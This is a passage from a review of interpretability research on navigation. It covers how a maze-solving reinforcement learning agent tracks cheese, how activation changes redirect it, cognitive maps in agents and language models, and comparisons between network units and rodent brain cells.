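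The researchers collected about 5,000 test mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner and close to the decision square, both in walking distance and in a straight line.

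Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The figures also fit a single preference between the cheese and the corner that varies with distance. The researchers further suggest that cheese attracts the agent by being close on the screen, since straight-line distance mattered in addition to walking distance. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and in four of the 13 networks they compared, straight-line distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

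To find out how the network tracks the cheese, the researchers examined the activations about halfway through the network. The network has 128 *channels* at that point, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the picture of the maze, so a number at the top left of the grid relates to the top left of the picture. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at the channels, and picked out 11 in which the high numbers followed it.

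They then replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent of the time when it was not.

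A smaller test in the appendix gives a less clear-cut result. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because most squares are in corridors, where there is little to decide. Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the 11 chosen channels, as the researchers expected. But by this measure, 70 per cent of the effect (0.88 of 1.26) remained when the cheese was not moved, so the channels must also carry other information that affects the policy.

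### Redirecting the agent with one number

The 128 channels contain 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues set just one of these numbers to 5.5, in a channel that follows the cheese. The agent then often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the change at each open square in turn and calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

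where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path of n moves to that square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with one changed number and 0.695 with one changed number in each of the 11 channels.

These scores are not success rates. On a ten-move path, an agent with a score of 0.647 has only a 1.3 per cent chance of making all ten moves correctly, because 0.647 to the power of ten is 0.013. It may reach the target more often than that, because it can turn back after a wrong move. An agent that was certain of nine moves but nearly always took the wrong turn at the only junction would get the same score.

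The redirection worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and it worked less well in larger mazes. The researchers chose the value of 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of their changes, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it.

The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector as the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

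If the vectors controlled how strongly the agent pursued each goal, adding either one should have strengthened that pursuit and subtracting it should have weakened it. In most of the examples that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese vector led the agent to make the same moves as when the cheese was missing from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first.

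The changes may therefore have altered the network's information about where the cheese was without changing its goal. Even so, they show that the network detects cheese well outside the training region and that the policy uses that information. This makes a general failure to detect displaced cheese, which the paths had left open as a possibility, an unlikely explanation for the trips to the corner. It is still unclear why the agent chooses the corner over the cheese in some mazes, because the researchers did not identify the channels responsible for that choice.

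Later work on this maze has mainly studied training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt it with a fixed size and a simpler way of placing the walls, and studied which training mazes make agents follow the cheese. Nobody has yet shown whether agents that reliably follow the cheese depend on similar channels.

### Does reward produce a map?

Psychologists call an internal representation of how places relate to one another a *cognitive map*. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues seemed to have one, because the researchers could decode the agents' past and future positions from their activations. But these agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. When the researchers removed this task, they could no longer decode position better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

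Reward alone did not produce a decodable map in these agents. The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents needed the map, because removing a training task changes everything the network learns afterwards. A more direct test would be to train an agent fully and then disable the units that encode position.

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, argue that an agent can develop a map without such a task. Their agent navigated random mazes of 10 by 10 squares, seeing only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact. They trained its network with an evolutionary method, testing 100,000 slightly altered copies at a time and shifting the network's weights towards the copies that ended with the shortest paths. In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal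 96 per cent of the time.

Li and Liu turned each path into a small image and found ten combinations of the network's activations that closely matched ten features of these images, with correlations above 0.8. The agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. It took about 50 when the researchers started it with the best-matching activations from the best route, even if they filled the rest of its memory with random numbers. When they instead randomised the best-matching activations and kept the others, it took about 250 steps again.

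Li and Liu write in the introduction that disturbing these activations doubled the length of the paths and halved the success rate. The histograms of settling times show a milder effect, with the agent losing its head start but doing no worse than usual. The histograms do show that the activations carry useful knowledge of the maze, but that knowledge could be a map or a memorised sequence of turns, since either would speed up the agent just as much. Li and Liu could distinguish between these by supplying the activations and then starting the agent from a different square, where a map would still help but a fixed sequence of turns would not.

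### Exploring makes for better maps

Two studies suggest that the experience a network learns from affects the kind of map it forms. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, built an agent that learned to predict the result of its next move in a branching maze with 127 locations. The agent either explored, by choosing the moves it expected to learn most from, or headed for a reward. The researchers varied how often it switched from exploring to seeking the reward but kept the network and its training objective the same.

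In the agents that explored most, the activations were arranged by depth in the maze and separated inward from outward journeys. This organisation was weaker in agents that mostly sought the reward. The agents that reached the reward fastest explored most of the time but occasionally headed for it. Because only the behaviour differed, the experiment gives good evidence that exploring caused the better organisation. However, the researchers did not alter any activations, so the experiment does not show that the agents used this organisation to navigate.

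Shilova and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on the recorded paths of real mice. The networks were better organised when the mouse had spread its visits more evenly over the maze. The maps in these networks come from a model of each mouse's experience, and the researchers had no recordings from the animals' brains.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) intervened on activations. They trained small language models on written descriptions of journeys through 4-by-4 grids. The descriptions consisted of the names of squares and words such as "NORTH". One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to give the shortest path between two squares after a description of a walk that visited every square once. A third started as a copy of the shortest-path model and was trained further with descriptions of random walks instead.

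The researchers could accurately decode a square's coordinates from the random-walk model by the eighth of its 12 layers (R² of about 0.93). To test whether the model relied on these coordinates, they set the activations for all the earlier direction words to zero from a chosen layer onwards. A model that has already computed its position no longer needs those words. The model almost always failed to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps when the zeroing started in the early layers, but it was right every time when the zeroing started at the eighth layer. The two shortest-path models improved only gradually as the zeroing started later, and they depended on the direction words in every layer.

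The third model shows most clearly why the intervention was needed. After its extra training, it could find shortest paths from incomplete random walks with more than 97 per cent accuracy, and its activations looked more like a grid than those of the model it came from. Both improvements suggested that it had begun to use a map, but the intervention showed that it still depended on the direction words as much as before. The contrast with the random-walk model is less certain, because the models were doing different tasks.

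A network can also take shortcuts without planning them on a map in the usual way. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) gave a network records of exploration in an unfamiliar grid and trained it to choose the best next move. Given a record of a roundabout route to a reward, the network took a shorter route in more than 60 per cent of tests, often through squares missing from the record, compared with 2 per cent for a policy that moved at random. Fang and Rajan conclude from the network's internal workings that it stored partial calculations alongside its records of the grid and retrieved them when choosing a move, a method that differs from both standard model-based planning and standard model-free learning.

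Large language models seem to use another method. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that the text had not stated. The models mostly stored separate links between pairs of items and combined them when necessary, without placing everything in one coordinate system. The researchers altered a small set of these links to implant "false memories", which changed the models' answers in predictable ways. Two systems can therefore both correctly infer unstated relationships, one by using coordinates and the other by combining links.

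### Similar responses in networks and brains

Lan and colleagues compare their agents' units with cells in rodent brains. Some cells respond near the edges of an enclosure, others near landmarks, and others to a particular object in a particular place. The agents had units of all three kinds.

This kind of similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any navigator that does well in this task must track roughly where it is and which landmarks are near, so researchers who look for responses to place and landmarks are likely to find them. A car's odometer and a satellite receiver give nearly the same distance for a journey, but the odometer counts wheel turns and the receiver uses radio signals. Their readings diverge only when someone interferes, for instance by spinning the wheels while the car is on a jack.

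Some of the agents' responses may also come directly from the way the researchers coded the inputs, which are nothing like those an animal's brain receives. The program gave estimated coordinates for landmarks and the goal but zeros for ordinary squares, so a unit could respond near landmarks just by reacting to nonzero numbers. It coded walls as 65, the largest number used for any square, which may help explain why many of the place units were most active near the edges.

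Lan and colleagues also found no strong evidence that their agents had units resembling *grid cells*, which mammals have in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell becomes active at many regularly spaced points across the floor, and many neuroscientists think these cells help an animal calculate the direction to a goal. The agents still chose directions well, so an agent can do this task without grid cells.

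Animals may still need them, because the program gave the agents estimated coordinates, while an animal has to construct its own sense of position. A grid of 8 by 8 squares also leaves little room for a repeating pattern to appear. Lan and colleagues note that earlier networks developed more brain-like responses when researchers trained them with supervised or predictive objectives, and they doubt that reward alone can produce the variety of responses found in mammals.

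Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite findings that common measures of similarity between a network and a brain can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Comparing the effects of damage would be more informative. Lan and colleagues liken the vector units, whose responses stayed stable from grid to grid, to the entorhinal and prefrontal cortex, and the units whose responses changed with the landmarks to the hippocampus. If these units and brain regions are alike in function as well as in their responses, people with damage to the hippocampus should have particular trouble when only pictures are available, and people with damage to the entorhinal cortex when only arrows are. The test would be difficult because injuries are rarely confined to one of these regions. A matching double dissociation would show that people and agents divide navigation into similar functions, though the corresponding parts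 could still use different calculations.
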